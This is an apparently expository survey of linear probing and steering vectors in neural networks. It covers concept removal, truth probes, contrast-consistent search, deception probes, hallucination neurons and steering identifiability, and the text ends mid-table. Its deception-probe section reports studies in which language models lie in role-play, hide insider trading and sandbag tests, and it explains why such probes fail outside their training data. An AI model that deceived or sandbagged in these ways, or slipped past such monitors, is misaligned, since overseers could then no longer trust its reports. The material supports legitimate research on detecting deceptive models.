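In the two-feature model, the discriminant uses the correlate because the concept's own coordinate is noisy. Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022) prove in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* that a maximum-margin probe generally uses the correlate even when the concept's features already classify every training example correctly.

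The margin is the distance from the boundary to the nearest training example, and the examples at that distance are the margin points. A maximum-margin probe makes the margin as large as possible, and stochastic gradient descent tends to do the same on separable data.

The lemma assumes conditions that should favour a clean probe. The network is frozen, its activation splits into concept features z_p and other features z_m, and z_p alone separates the two classes perfectly with a boundary through the origin. The best probe that uses only z_p has a few margin points. If some linear function of z_m, also with its boundary at zero, labels all of them correctly, then the maximum-margin probe on the full activation puts non-zero weight on z_m.

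The proof tilts the clean probe slightly and shows that its margin grows. Let w be the clean probe's weights and let y = ±1 be the label. Scale w so that y(w·z_p) equals 1 at the margin points, and is therefore greater than 1 at all other examples. Let ε be a unit vector for which β = y(ε·z_m) is positive at every margin point, which exists by assumption. For a small angle θ, consider the probe

cos θ (w·z_p) + ‖w‖ sin θ (ε·z_m).

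Its weight vector has the same length as w for every θ, so a higher score means a greater distance from the boundary. At a margin point, the score multiplied by the label is

cos θ + ‖w‖β sin θ.

For small θ, the cosine falls below 1 by only about θ²/2, while the other term adds about ‖w‖βθ, so the total is greater than 1. The remaining examples started above 1 and stay there if θ is small enough. Every example is now farther from the boundary than the clean probe's margin, so the clean probe was not the maximum-margin solution.

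An example with four texts shows how large the effect can be. Suppose the formal texts are a mildly formal long one at (1, 1) and a very formal short one at (3, −1), and the informal texts are their mirror images at (−1, −1) and (−3, 1). Formality alone separates the classes with a margin of 1, and the mildly formal and mildly informal texts are the margin points. Length also classifies both of these correctly, so the lemma applies. The maximum-margin probe weights formality and length equally and has a margin of √2, or about 1.41.

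Length matches formality in only two of the four texts, so the two labels are uncorrelated overall. The difference of means is (4, 0), which has no length component. Here the maximum-margin probe picks up length and the difference of means doesn't, which is the reverse of what happened with the letters and messages. The maximum-margin probe also does worse on new data. It gives a mildly formal short text at (1, −1) a score of 0, so it can't classify the text, although the clean probe would classify it correctly.

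Kumar and colleagues show that their condition is also necessary when the concept occupies a single coordinate, but in that case it is very easy to satisfy. With continuous data, usually just one example lies closest to the boundary, and any feature that is nonzero for that example can classify it correctly. The lemma therefore applies to accidental quirks of one or two difficult examples as well as to systematic correlates such as length. It also doesn't give the size of the unwanted weight, which could be negligible, so it is best read as a proof that perfect separability doesn't guarantee a clean probe, rather than as an estimate of how contaminated real probes are.

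### Removing a concept with a probe

The contamination matters especially when researchers use a probe to delete a concept from a network. Null-space projection trains a linear probe for the concept and then removes the part of each activation that lies along the probe's weights. With weights w of length 1, the new activation is

h′ = h − (w·h)w.

The result lies in the probe's null space, the set of directions along which its output doesn't change. The usual procedure is then to train another probe on the new activations and repeat the step until probes can no longer detect the concept.

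Suppose a model's task is to judge length and a researcher wants to remove formality from its activations. The task classifier reads only the length coordinate l and ignores the formality coordinate f, so a correct removal would leave it unaffected. But if the formality probe has the tilted weights (1, 0.33), one projection changes the length coordinate to

0.90l − 0.30f.

A long formal text now has a length coordinate of 0.61 and a long informal one has 1.20. After the removal, the classifier uses formality, which it didn't do before. With equal weights on the two features, as in the example with four texts, the new length coordinate is (l − f)/2, which is zero for every text in which length and formality agree.

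Repeating the step can't repair this, because later projections can't restore the information an earlier one discarded. The repetition may also continue too long. Even if the first probe removed exactly a, length would still predict formality in the two-feature model, so the next probe would find length and remove that too. Kumar and colleagues prove that each projection along a new direction shrinks the activation, and that enough of them can destroy all the information in it.

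They tested this on classifiers that shouldn't have needed any concept removal. They trained each classifier only on examples with the same value of the unwanted concept, so it had no reason to learn the concept. They then applied null-space projection, varying how often the task label matched the concept label in the probes' training data, from half of the examples to all of them.

In a synthetic task, the classifier had to detect whether a sentence contained number words, and the unwanted concept was sentence length. At every correlation strength, projection eventually reduced the classifier's accuracy to the 50% expected from guessing, and it did so faster when the correlation was stronger.

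Kumar and colleagues also used the language model RoBERTa on three real tasks. The first was to detect contradictions between paired sentences, and the unwanted concept was the presence of negation words such as "never". Whenever contradictions and negation words were correlated, the classifier did no better than guessing. The other two tasks used tweets, with the author's gender and race as the unwanted concepts. Accuracy fell below 60% when these concepts were correlated with the task label.

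On the sentence pairs, the task classifier didn't collapse when the labels were uncorrelated, which suggests that the correlation caused the damage. On the synthetic task it collapsed even with uncorrelated labels, so the number of projections may be responsible there. The classifier was also frozen throughout these runs. A frozen classifier can fail because the information it needs has moved to another direction, so its failure doesn't prove that the information is gone.

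Stopping the removal as soon as accuracy starts to fall doesn't reliably help. On the synthetic task, when the labels matched in 80% of the examples, accuracy began to fall after about seven projections. At that point, changing a sentence's length changed the classifier's predicted probability by about 25 percentage points, more than before the removal.

These results undermine amnesic probing, which tests whether a model uses a concept by removing the concept with null-space projection and measuring the model's performance on its task. If performance drops, the researcher concludes that the model was using the concept. But the classifiers in these experiments did not use the concept, and their performance dropped anyway. A drop may mean only that the concept's probe was tilted towards features the task needs.

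Comparing the drop with the effect of removing random directions wouldn't solve this, because random directions rarely coincide with the features the task needs. A better control, which Kumar and colleagues recommend for any removal method, is to apply the method to a clean classifier and check that it doesn't make the classifier use the concept. If performance stays the same after a removal, the result is also hard to interpret without independent evidence that the concept is gone.

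Adversarial removal trains the network and a probe together, rewarding the network for solving its task and making the probe fail. Kumar and colleagues measured how much the resulting classifiers still relied on the concept by comparing their accuracy with a clean classifier's on examples that break the correlation. On the contradiction task, adversarial training reduced the reliance but left much of it. It made no significant difference on the tweets. On the synthetic task, it introduced some reliance where ordinary training had produced none.

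This is hard to detect from the probe's accuracy. If a task feature matches the concept in 80% of examples, a probe can reach 80% accuracy from that feature alone, even after the concept's own features have been removed. So we can't tell from an accuracy of 80% whether the removal was complete. Kumar and colleagues prove, under their assumptions, that a contaminated representation can give the same probe accuracy as a clean one and a larger margin on the main task, so training may produce the contaminated one.

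Their theory assumes a frozen activation with neatly separated features, but their experiments do not. They tested only these two removal methods, and they conjecture that any other method based on probing classifiers will fail in similar ways.

### Probes that never saw the concept

The examples so far involve correlates that the researcher knows about. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues looked for unknown ones with the false-positive probes described earlier. They used a late layer of ResNet50, an image-recognition network, and tested each probe on 100 new images with the concept and 100 without it.

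The training set for each false-positive probe contained no images of the concept. Its 50 positive examples were images that the standard probe had wrongly classified as containing the concept, and its 50 negative examples were the same as the standard probe's.

Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues interpret the average cosine similarity of 0.62 between the two directions as substantial overlap. Their baseline is the similarity between probes for different objects that appear in similar scenes. It is 0.44 for "sink" and "toilet", and 0.54 for "countertop" and "toilet", the most similar pair they list. But a standard probe and its false-positive probe share the same negative images, which by itself raises their similarity, while each probe in the baseline has its own set.

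Two directions computed with the same negatives can be similar even when there is no real difference between the groups of images. Suppose the positives, the false positives and the shared negatives are all random draws from the same pool, with 50 images in each group. Each group's mean equals the pool's mean plus a sampling error, which is e₁ for the positives, e₂ for the false positives and e₃ for the negatives. If both directions are differences of means, they are e₁ − e₃ and e₂ − e₃. In a space with many dimensions, independent errors are nearly perpendicular, and these are about equally long because the groups are the same size. The dot product of the two directions is therefore about ‖e₃‖², and each has a squared length of about 2‖e₃‖², so their cosine similarity is about 0.5.

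The real probes used logistic regression, for which 0.5 is only a rough baseline. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues found that logistic regression and the difference of means gave almost identical directions with 10 training images, but different ones with 50. Still, the baseline for 0.62 is probably closer to 0.5 than to zero.

The choice of false positives also makes the two probes more similar. The researchers chose only images that the standard probe scores as positive, and that probe classifies all the shared negatives correctly. Its direction therefore separates the false-positive probe's training images perfectly, so we should expect some resemblance between the two probes whatever features the standard probe uses.

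The false-positive probes' accuracy of 74%, against 81% for the standard probes, is harder to dismiss. If the supposed false positives had been random images without the concept, these probes' expected accuracy would have been only 50%, with or without shared negatives. The probes must have relied on something that the false positives share with real examples of the concept, though it need not be a correlate.

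Removing the correlate from the two-feature model leaves h = s·a + noise, with σ² = 0.25. The standard probe is then a, and its accuracy is 97.7%. Its false positives are examples without the concept in which noise pushed the a coordinate above zero. The difference of means between these and ordinary negatives also points along a. With the boundary halfway between the two averages, this false-positive probe is about 94% accurate. Given enough data, its similarity to the standard probe is 1, even though the model contains no correlate.

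In images, the equivalent of this noise would be things that resemble the concept, such as a cow that partly activates the features for "horse". The accuracy and the cosine can't distinguish a horse probe that responds to cows from one that responds to pasture, so one has to look at the images.

Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues did so and found both kinds. The false positives for "dog" suggested that the probe was responding to features of living animals, which are arguably part of what a dog looks like. The false positives for "car", however, showed roads and buildings, and sky seemed to affect the score for "building". Maps of which regions contributed to the score showed that probes for "building" often relied on the upper corners of the picture, perhaps because they were detecting sky there.

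They also subtracted from the standard "car" direction its component along the false-positive direction. The synthetic images they generated to match the result contained fewer roads and less vegetation. This supports the view that the shared component contained scenery, though the subtraction would also remove any genuine car features the two directions shared.

Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues also changed the correlate directly. They replaced the background of each test image with a random one that didn't contain the concept, so the background could no longer help predict the concept. This matches the middle column of the table above, where the correlation is zero. Over five repetitions, the average accuracy of standard probes fell from 82.9% to 55.1%, a little above chance. The difference of means fell from 80.4% to 53.5%.

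Part of the fall may come from the editing itself, since an object pasted onto a random background looks unnatural. The researchers also trained probes with outlines of the objects, to encourage them to use the object rather than its surroundings. These probes were less accurate than standard ones on normal images, at 63.3%, but lost much less accuracy when the background changed, falling to 59.0%. If the edited images were just hard to classify, both kinds of probe should have lost about the same amount, so the difference is good evidence that standard probes rely heavily on the background. But no method exceeded 61% on the edited images, so either these images are difficult for every linear probe or this layer represents many of the objects poorly.

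As the number of training images rose, standard probes became more accurate on both normal and edited images, while the difference-of-means method hardly improved. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues explain that if a spurious feature appears in 99 of 100 positive images, the one counterexample barely changes the average. A classifier can move its boundary in response to such a counterexample, if the training data contain one.

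## Language-model probes that follow a correlate

A probe that works on one set of texts can fail on another for several reasons. It may have relied on a spurious correlate, which is what researchers often conclude. The model may instead represent the concept along a different direction in the new texts. Or the direction may still work, but all the scores have shifted, so the probe's threshold is in the wrong place.

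AUROC helps rule out a shifted threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen positive example scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one, so it doesn't depend on any threshold. Training a second probe on the new texts shows whether their activations still contain the concept. Neither check shows whether the first probe followed a correlate or the concept is encoded differently in the new texts, which is usually the hardest part to determine.

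### Truth probes and the word "not"

A truth probe predicts from a language model's activations whether a statement is true. Azaria and Mitchell trained small neural networks, rather than single directions, as probes on statements about topics such as animals, cities and chemical elements, and tested each probe on a topic it hadn't seen. Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) rebuilt the method for LLaMA-30B in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*. Their probes correctly classified 81% to 83% of unseen statements about scientific facts, depending on the layer.

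Almost all of these statements were affirmative. Levinstein and Herrmann then negated some of them, producing sentences such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". Accuracy on the negated facts was 37–41%. For statements about companies, accuracy fell from 72–77% to 43–56%.

About half of the negated statements were true, so guessing would have given 50%. At 37% accuracy, the probe must be ranking many of them in the wrong order, because a shifted threshold alone can't push accuracy that far below 50%. If true statements tend to score higher than false ones, more true statements than false ones exceed any threshold, and accuracy on balanced data stays above 50%.

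*The Geometry of Truth* (Marks and Tegmark, 2023) suggests a feature that would cause this, which is how closely the two names in a sentence are associated. In sentences about cities, closely associated names appear in true affirmative statements, such as "Beijing is in China", but in false negated ones, such as "Beijing is not in China".

The probability of a text also correlates with its truth on some datasets and anticorrelates on others. Marks and Tegmark found that the log-probability LLaMA-2-70B assigned to a statement had a correlation of 0.85 with its truth for affirmative statements about cities, and −0.63 for negated ones. For statements about Spanish translations, the correlations were 0.95 and −0.89. They also trained probes to separate likely from unlikely endings of non-factual text. These probes classified the affirmative translation statements accurately but did worse than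 chance on datasets where truth and probability were negatively correlated. A probe for likely text can therefore be mistaken for a truth probe if it is tested only where likely statements tend to be true.

Adding negated statements about cities to the training data improved accuracy on other datasets, mostly on negated translations. Marks and Tegmark also found that probes trained on both "x is larger than y" and "x is smaller than y" generalised better than probes trained on the first form alone. On the two larger LLaMA-2 models, the probes trained on both forms classified over 95% of the Spanish translations correctly. Statements of the first form are true when the larger number comes first, and statements of the second form are true when it comes second, so a probe that classifies both forms correctly can't rely on the order of the numbers alone.

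### A worked example with two directions

Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, describe the problem with a simple formula. Let τ be +1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and let p be +1 for an affirmative statement and −1 for a negated one. They approximate the activation as

h ≈ μ + τ·t_G + τp·t_P

where μ is the average activation for that topic and sentence type. The vector t_G is a general truth direction, and t_P is a direction whose relation to truth flips with negation.

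For simple statements, the product τp has a plain meaning. It is +1 when the two things named in the sentence belong together and −1 when they don't, which is essentially Marks and Tegmark's "close association". Suppose that t_G = (2, 0) and t_P = (0, 3), and that we have subtracted μ. The difference of means on affirmative statements is (4, 6), which has the same direction as (2, 3). Scoring all four kinds of statement with (2, 3) gives:

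| Statement | Truth (τ) | Association (τp) | Activation | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France | +1 | +1 | (2, 3) | 13 |
| Paris is in Spain | −1 | −1 | (−2, −3) | −13 |
| Paris is not in France | −1 | +1 | (−2, 3) | 5 |
| Paris is not in Spain | +1 | −1 | (2, −3) | −5 |

The probe is perfect on affirmative statements and wrong on every negated one. In general, the affirmative direction is t_G + t_P, and it separates true from false negated statements by

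2(t_G + t_P)·(t_G − t_P) = 2(‖t_G‖² − ‖t_P‖²).

If t_P is longer than t_G, the order reverses, as in the table. If they have equal length, the probe is no better than chance on negated statements. If t_G is longer, the probe still works, though less well.

This fits what Marks and Tegmark observed in LLaMA-2-13B. In early layers, the axis from false to true for negated statements about cities pointed the opposite way from the axis for affirmative ones. In later layers the two axes were perpendicular, and later still they aligned. The formula gives this sequence if t_P starts out longer than t_G and ends up shorter.

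In the two-feature model, association correlates with truth at ρ = 1 in affirmative data, so those data can't separate the two. With equal numbers of affirmative and negated statements, ρ = 0 and the difference of means is 2t_G.

Levinstein and Herrmann added 550 negated statements about companies to their training data and tested the new probes on negated facts. Accuracy rose only to between 53% and 60%, and they concluded that the original probes had probably not found a representation of truth. But the training data also included about 16,000 other statements, so only about 3% were negated and ρ was still about 0.93. We should expect probes trained on such data to do poorly even if the model has a good truth direction.

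Bürger and colleagues learned the direction t_G from LLaMA3-8B's activations on equal numbers of affirmative and negated statements about six topics. It separated true from false statements of both kinds with an AUROC of 0.98. It also worked on statements joined by "and" or "or" and on German translations, none of which were in the training data.

As with formality and length, the activations fit two descriptions. The model may have one truth direction, t_G, and a separate association direction, t_P, which is a spurious correlate. Or it may encode truth differently in negated sentences, with t_G + t_P as the truth direction for affirmative statements and t_G − t_P for negated ones. t_G also works on new kinds of sentence, which is a good reason to prefer the first description, because otherwise sentences with "and", sentences with "or" and sentences in German might each have needed their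 own direction. It would be stronger evidence if changing t_G and t_P separately had different effects on the model's answers, but Bürger and colleagues leave such interventions to future work.

Learning a general truth feature may also help a model predict text. In *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025) trained a one-layer model on data in which true statements tend to occur with other true statements, so knowing whether the text so far is true helps to predict what follows. The model first memorised individual facts and later learned to separate true statements from false ones linearly.

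Other correlates remain even when the training data balances affirmative and negated statements. When Bürger and colleagues removed both t_G and t_P from the activations, a new probe could still separate true from false statements about cities, but it failed on other topics. They attribute this to features that correlate with truth only within one topic. To limit the influence of these features, they trained on equal numbers of statements from each topic. They also found that affirmative and negated statements need slightly different thresholds, so their classifier adjusts for this with a third direction that distinguishes the two kinds of statement.

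They then tested the classifiers on role-play scenarios in which LLaMA3-8B sometimes lied, such as an estate agent hiding a termite problem. After they set aside ambiguous replies, 49 lies and 55 truthful replies remained. Their method classified 94% correctly, the difference of means 91%, and logistic regression only 79%. Logistic regression had been the most accurate method on unseen topics, at 95%. These accuracies are for a fixed threshold, so we can't tell whether logistic regression found a worse direction or a worse threshold.

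All these datasets consist of uncontroversial statements. Marks and Tegmark acknowledge that their probes might therefore be detecting what is commonly believed rather than what is true. Negated statements don't separate the two possibilities, because "Paris is not in Spain" is also true and widely believed.

### Contrast-consistent search

Labels are a problem for truth probes because they record what people think is true rather than what the model represents as true. Burns and colleagues proposed contrast-consistent search (CCS), which doesn't use labels. It turns each question into a pair of texts, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No", and looks for a feature that takes opposite values on the two.

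Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, set out the method before criticising it. First, it standardises the activations of all the "Yes" texts and all the "No" texts separately, which removes most of the difference between the two words. Then it trains a linear probe with outputs between 0 and 1. If x⁺ and x⁻ are the two texts of a pair, the probe minimises the sum over all pairs of

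[p(x⁺) − (1 − p(x⁻))]² + min{p(x⁺), p(x⁻)}².

The first term is zero if the two outputs add up to 1, as the probabilities of a statement and its negation should. The second term prevents the probe from giving 0.5 to everything. A perfect truth probe gives 1 to one text and 0 to the other, so its loss is zero.

Many other probes also have zero loss. Let h be any yes-or-no property of a question, such as whether it mentions an animal, with 1 for yes and 0 for no. A probe with p(x⁺) = h and p(x⁻) = 1 − h has zero loss because its outputs add up to 1 and one of them is always 0. Farquhar and colleagues also prove that, for a corrected version of the loss, any CCS probe can be converted into one that classifies the questions in any other way and has the same loss.

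These theorems show that the objective doesn't identify truth, but not that a linear probe can express every such property or that training would find it. A linear probe can follow h only if the difference between the "Yes" and "No" activations depends on h, because anything the two texts share cancels out.

Farquhar and colleagues wrote prompts asking whether film reviews were positive or negative, and appended "Banana" to a random half and "Shed" to the rest. They tested three unsupervised methods, CCS, principal component analysis (PCA) and k-means clustering, on activations from DeepMind's Chinchilla-70B. All three fell to 50% accuracy on sentiment. PCA and k-means instead separated the prompts by the added word. CCS results varied across 50 random starting points, but many of its probes identified the added word with 100% accuracy.

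Adding "Banana" to a dataset is unrealistic, so in a second experiment Farquhar and colleagues inserted the opinion of a character called Alice, again at random. All three methods then predicted Alice's opinion better than the sentiment of the review. It is easier to see why a linear probe can do this than in the "Banana" experiment, since the model may well represent whether the answer in the prompt agrees with Alice. An instruction-tuned model, T5-FLAN-XXL, showed an equally clear effect only when the prompt repeated her opinion several times. In a third experiment, on classifying texts by topic, the prompt described only Alice's general position. Almost half of the CCS probes still followed her position on the texts to which it applied.

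CCS failed because its objective has many solutions, and it found the most prominent feature. The activations still encoded the sentiment in an ordinary way, since a plot of them showed groups for both the review's sentiment and the added word. The added words and opinions were random, so they didn't predict the sentiment and weren't spurious correlates. Labels would therefore have ruled out these particular features immediately.

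CCS has an advantage over a probe trained on affirmative statements when each pair consists of a statement and its negation, such as "Paris is in France" and "Paris is not in France". In Bürger and colleagues' formula, with the averages removed, the two activations are τ(t_G + t_P) and τ(−t_G + t_P), where τ is the truth of the affirmative version. The association term, τt_P, is the same in both, so a probe that relied on it would give both texts similar outputs, which the loss penalises. In Bürger and colleagues' tests, CCS was 85% accurate on unseen topics, well below logistic regression with labels.

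### Deception probes under distribution shift

A probe for falsehood may not detect deception. Berger (2026), in *Probing the Limits of the Lie Detector Approach to LLM Deception*, tested three open models and found that some could reliably deceive by making misleading statements that weren't false. A truth probe could classify all of those statements correctly and still miss the deception.

Deception probes therefore usually learn from examples of deceptive behaviour. In 2025, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at Apollo Research trained several kinds of probe on Llama-3.3-70B and tested them on situations outside the training data, including a model concealing insider trading and a model deliberately doing badly on a test of its abilities (sandbagging).

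In *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, Yoo and Skapars (2026) use some of the same datasets with a smaller model, Llama-3.1-8B. They trained a probe on role-play scenarios and tested it on three others. Its AUROC was 0.874 when the model had to confirm or deny insider trading, 0.706 when the model wrote a report about its trades, and only 0.606 for sandbagging.

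AUROC doesn't depend on a threshold, so a shifted threshold can't explain these results. Yoo and Skapars also trained probes on each new dataset, using only the 100 directions along which the role-play activations varied most. The AUROCs rose to 0.950, 0.936 and 0.869. The activations therefore contained enough information to detect deception in every setting, and the role-play probe had missed much of it.

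That could still mean that the model encodes deception differently when it sandbags. However, when Yoo and Skapars restricted the role-play probe to a small subset of the 100 directions, which they chose using labels from the new dataset, it performed nearly as well as the probes trained on that dataset. So one direction can work fairly well in both settings, which suggests that the original probe gave too much weight to features specific to role-play. The evidence is weaker because they used the new labels to choose the subset, and it comes from one model and one training set.

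Carefully chosen training data can remove some correlates in advance. In *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, Bajwa and Poesio (2026) train deception probes on pairs in which the assistant's words are identical and only the system prompt differs, telling the assistant to be honest or deceptive. The probes use only the activations for the assistant's words, so they can't rely on vocabulary or length. But those activations also carry information from earlier in the text, so the probes might still detect the instruction to deceive rather than an intention to do so.

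Sycophancy here means agreeing with a user's false claim, so its obvious correlate is agreement itself. Bajwa and Poesio include cases in which the user is right and the assistant honestly agrees, and these make up 29% of the non-sycophantic examples. With the two classes equally common, a probe that detected only agreement would still be right about 85% of the time, but it would misclassify every honest agreement. Accuracy on those examples is therefore a better test than overall accuracy of whether a probe detects more than agreement.

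Evaluation-awareness probes, which are meant to detect whether a model represents a prompt as a test, need the same kind of check. Suppose every test prompt in the training data is a multiple-choice question and every ordinary prompt is a chat message. Held-out accuracy then can't show whether the probe detects the concept or the format. Rewriting the tests as chat messages and the ordinary requests as multiple-choice questions would help separate the two. If the scores follow the format, the probe relies on a correlate. If tests still score higher than ordinary prompts within each format, but one format scores higher overall, the direction works and the threshold needs adjusting.

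### Language proficiency across corpora

For some concepts, even the labels may change between datasets. Lyngbaek and Kristensen-McLachlan (2026), in *Multilingual Embedding Probes Fail to Generalize Across Learner Corpora*, trained probes to predict how well someone writes in a foreign language. They used 6,049 essays from nine corpora in seven languages, with levels from A1 (beginner) to C (advanced). They took activations from seven embedding models, which turn a text into a vector, and tried five kinds of probe, both linear and nonlinear.

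They measured agreement with the official levels by quadratic weighted kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance, and penalises errors by the square of their size. The average kappa over all the probes was 0.587 when the test essays came from the same mixture of corpora as the training essays. It fell to 0.379, about 35% lower, when the researchers withheld a whole corpus from training and tested on it.

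Lyngbaek and Kristensen-McLachlan conclude that the probes had learned features of the corpora, such as language and topic, instead of a general dimension of proficiency. This is plausible, because the corpora differ greatly in level. In the Italian corpus, only 2 of 806 essays are above B1, whereas in one of the English corpora only 1 of 488 is below B1. We calculate from their table of levels that giving every essay its corpus's average level, rounded, would achieve a kappa of about 0.23 on the pooled data, but zero within any single corpus. Part of the original 0.587 may therefore come from recognising the corpus.

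Unlike AUROC, kappa is sensitive to a shift in the scores. A probe that ranked the Italian essays perfectly but placed each one a level too high would have a kappa of only about 0.39, close to the average that the researchers call a collapse. They also report that predictions on unseen corpora become more evenly spread across the levels, so a constant shift probably doesn't fully explain the low kappa. Rank correlations within each corpus would show how well the probe still orders the essays.

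The proficiency levels may not mean the same thing in every corpus. One corpus averages three raters' judgements, another derives the levels from comparing essays in pairs, and a third bases them on the course the student was attending. A probe that had learned one standard perfectly would lose accuracy under another. The score of a baseline that uses only essay length, sentence length and word length also fell, from 0.446 to 0.336. This baseline doesn't use the embedding models' activations, so its decline shows that the corpora differ in ways that don't depend on how those models represent proficiency.

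### Different neurons with the same signal

Even a probe that transfers may not be unique. To find a small set of individual neurons that predict a behaviour, some researchers train a probe with an L1 penalty, which penalises the sum of the weights' absolute values and pushes most weights to exactly zero. The neurons that keep nonzero weights are not necessarily where the model represents the behaviour, because other sets of neurons may predict it equally well.

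Suppose two neurons, x₁ and x₂, always have the same value, and the best score requires w₁ + w₂ = 1. The penalty |w₁| + |w₂| is then 1 for (1, 0), for (0, 1) and for every split in between, so there is no unique solution. If either neuron's values are 1% larger than the other's, the penalty is smallest when that neuron gets a weight of about 0.99 and the other gets zero. A penalty on the squared weights would instead divide the weight almost equally between them.

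If one neuron encodes formality and the other encodes length, and the two always agree in the texts, an L1 probe could rely on length alone because of a trivial difference in scale.

In *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them*, Cavus, Sabu and colleagues (2026) test whether this happens with neurons that supposedly detect hallucinations (false answers that a model makes up). They had Gemma 3 4B, a small model from Google, answer each question ten times and kept only the questions it always got right or always got wrong. Of 348,160 neurons, the L1 probe selected 10 on a set of trivia questions, 8 on biomedical questions and 4 on questions from web searches.

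Of these 22 neurons, 19 had an absolute correlation above 0.7 with at least one neuron that the probe hadn't selected. When Cavus and colleagues resampled the training data and refitted the probe, the selections changed considerably. On the trivia questions, the average overlap was equivalent to two sets of ten neurons sharing six or seven. When they ranked the neurons with a squared-weight penalty, at most a quarter of the neurons selected with the L1 penalty were among the top neurons.

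The resampling is the most direct evidence of non-uniqueness. Two neurons with a correlation of 0.7 share only about half their variance, so they may not be interchangeable. Disagreement between the two penalties is also unsurprising, since one concentrates weight and the other spreads it. None of these tests shows that the chosen neurons follow a spurious correlate, because interchangeable neurons could all carry the same genuine signal.

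The web-search probe also transferred to biomedical questions, even though the probes for the two datasets had no selected neurons in common. Its AUROC was 0.809 on the biomedical questions, higher than its 0.702 on web-search questions. Comparing a probe's new score with its old one can therefore mislead when one dataset is easier than the other. A better comparison is with a probe trained on the new dataset, which achieved 0.969 on the biomedical questions.

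Despite its AUROC of 0.809, the web-search probe's balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracies on right and wrong answers) was only 54% on the biomedical questions. It ranked the answers fairly well, but its threshold was in the wrong place. The biomedical probe had an AUROC of only 0.626 on the trivia questions, compared with 0.811 for a probe trained on trivia. Changing the threshold could not close that gap, which could reflect either a correlate specific to biomedical questions or a different encoding of the same concept.

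## Why an effect on behaviour does not single out one direction

Researchers usually judge a steering vector by whether it changes the model's replies in the intended way. A vector can pass this test even if other vectors would also pass, or if the model doesn't normally use that direction to produce the behaviour.

### The null-space argument

Venkatesh and Kurapath try to prove the first of these points in *On the Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*. They call two steering vectors observationally equivalent if they give the same outputs for every prompt x and every strength α. Their proposition is that every steering vector v has infinitely many equivalents that point in other directions.

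The main proof uses a linear approximation. Let o be the model's logits, the scores from which it computes the probability of each next token. J(x) is the matrix of the logits' sensitivities, so its entries give the rate at which each logit changes as each entry of the activation increases. For a small change,

o(h + αv) − o(h) ≈ αJ(x)v.

Now take a vector v₀ in the null space of J(x), so that J(x)v₀ = 0. Then

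J(x)(v + v₀) = J(x)v + J(x)v₀ = J(x)v,

and v + v₀ changes the logits by the same amount as v. The same holds for v + 2v₀, v − 5v₀ and so on.

If activations have d entries and J has rank r, the null space has d − r dimensions. Venkatesh and Kurapath illustrate this with d = 4,096 and r of about 3,100, which leaves about 996 dimensions along which a steering vector could vary freely. These are example values, since Venkatesh and Kurapath did not estimate the null space of either of their models.

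Their second argument uses a change of coordinates that the next layer undoes. This change relates vectors in two different networks, so it doesn't give a second vector for the same frozen model.

### What the proof leaves out

The matrix J depends on the input x, so v and v + v₀ are equivalent on every prompt only if v₀ lies in the null space of J(x) for every x.

Many networks rescale an activation before they use it, so a direction that has no effect on one input can change the output on another. Suppose a network divides a two-entry activation by its length and computes the output from the result. On an input with activation (3, 0), adding (1, 0) gives (4, 0), and both rescale to (1, 0). On an input with activation (0, 3), adding (1, 0) gives (1, 3), which rescales to about (0.32, 0.95) instead of (0, 1). The direction with no effect on this second input is (0, 1), so the two inputs have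 no such direction in common.

Large null spaces don't necessarily overlap either. Two unrelated 996-dimensional subspaces of a 4,096-dimensional space generally share only the zero vector, because 996 + 996 is less than 4,096. An appendix to the paper argues that more prompts cannot remove the ambiguity, but it assumes the prompts share a null space.

Some parts of a network have a null space that is the same for every input. In each MLP layer of GPT-2 small, a weight matrix maps 3,072 hidden values to 768 outputs, so changes along at least 2,304 dimensions have no effect on its output. But researchers usually add steering vectors to the residual stream, the running total to which every layer adds its output. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, checked the residual stream of GPT-2 small after layer 8. They found no direction that lies in the null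 spaces of all later components, or even of just the query matrices in all later attention heads. The result covers only one small model, but it suggests that exact null directions may be rare where researchers usually steer.

J may also have full rank, since with about 50,000 tokens and 4,000 dimensions it need not have a null space. Venkatesh and Kurapath therefore refer to an effective rank, which counts only directions whose sensitivity exceeds some fraction of the largest, such as one ten-thousandth. The remaining directions still have weak effects.

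Suppose one unit of v changes the logits by 1 and one unit of v₀ changes them by 0.0001. Then v + v₀ is practically equivalent to v, but v + 10,000v₀ is not. Infinitely many vectors are still nearly equivalent to v, but they lie within a limited distance of it. More data can also help here, although the paper rules this out for exact null directions. Estimating the weak component as precisely as the strong one would take about 100 million times as many observations, because uncertainty is inversely proportional to sensitivity and to the square root of sample size.

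The linear approximation also limits the proof. The definition of equivalence requires equal outputs at every strength, but the proof only shows that the approximations are equal. Suppose a network computes f + g², where g is normally zero. The sensitivity to g is 2g, which is also zero, so the g direction is in the null space. Adding 0.1 to g changes the output by only 0.01, but adding 2 changes it by 4. Steering often uses large changes, and in the paper's experiment the strength goes up to twice the full difference of means.

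The argument therefore supports only the claim that many vectors can have nearly the same effect for a given prompt and a small change, which is weaker than the proposition. Experiments would need to test whether a useful number of these vectors remain equivalent across prompts and at normal steering strengths.

### Random perpendicular vectors

Venkatesh and Kurapath tested this on Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.1-8B with three traits: formality, politeness and humour. For each trait, they took the difference of means as v and drew random vectors v⊥ perpendicular to it. They then compared steering with v and with v + v⊥ on 100 new prompts, generating ten replies per prompt with each vector. They scored the trait automatically from 0 to 1, using marker words, sentence length and other features of style.

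They report the difference between the two sets of scores as Cohen's d, which is the difference in averages divided by the standard deviation. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect. With ten random vectors per trait, the average d was 0.080 for Qwen and 0.100 for Llama:

| Model and trait | Cohen's d, v against v + v⊥ | Correlation of scores | Efficacy of v⊥ alone, relative to v |
|---|---|---|---|
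| Qwen, formality | 0.075 | 0.285 | 100.4% |
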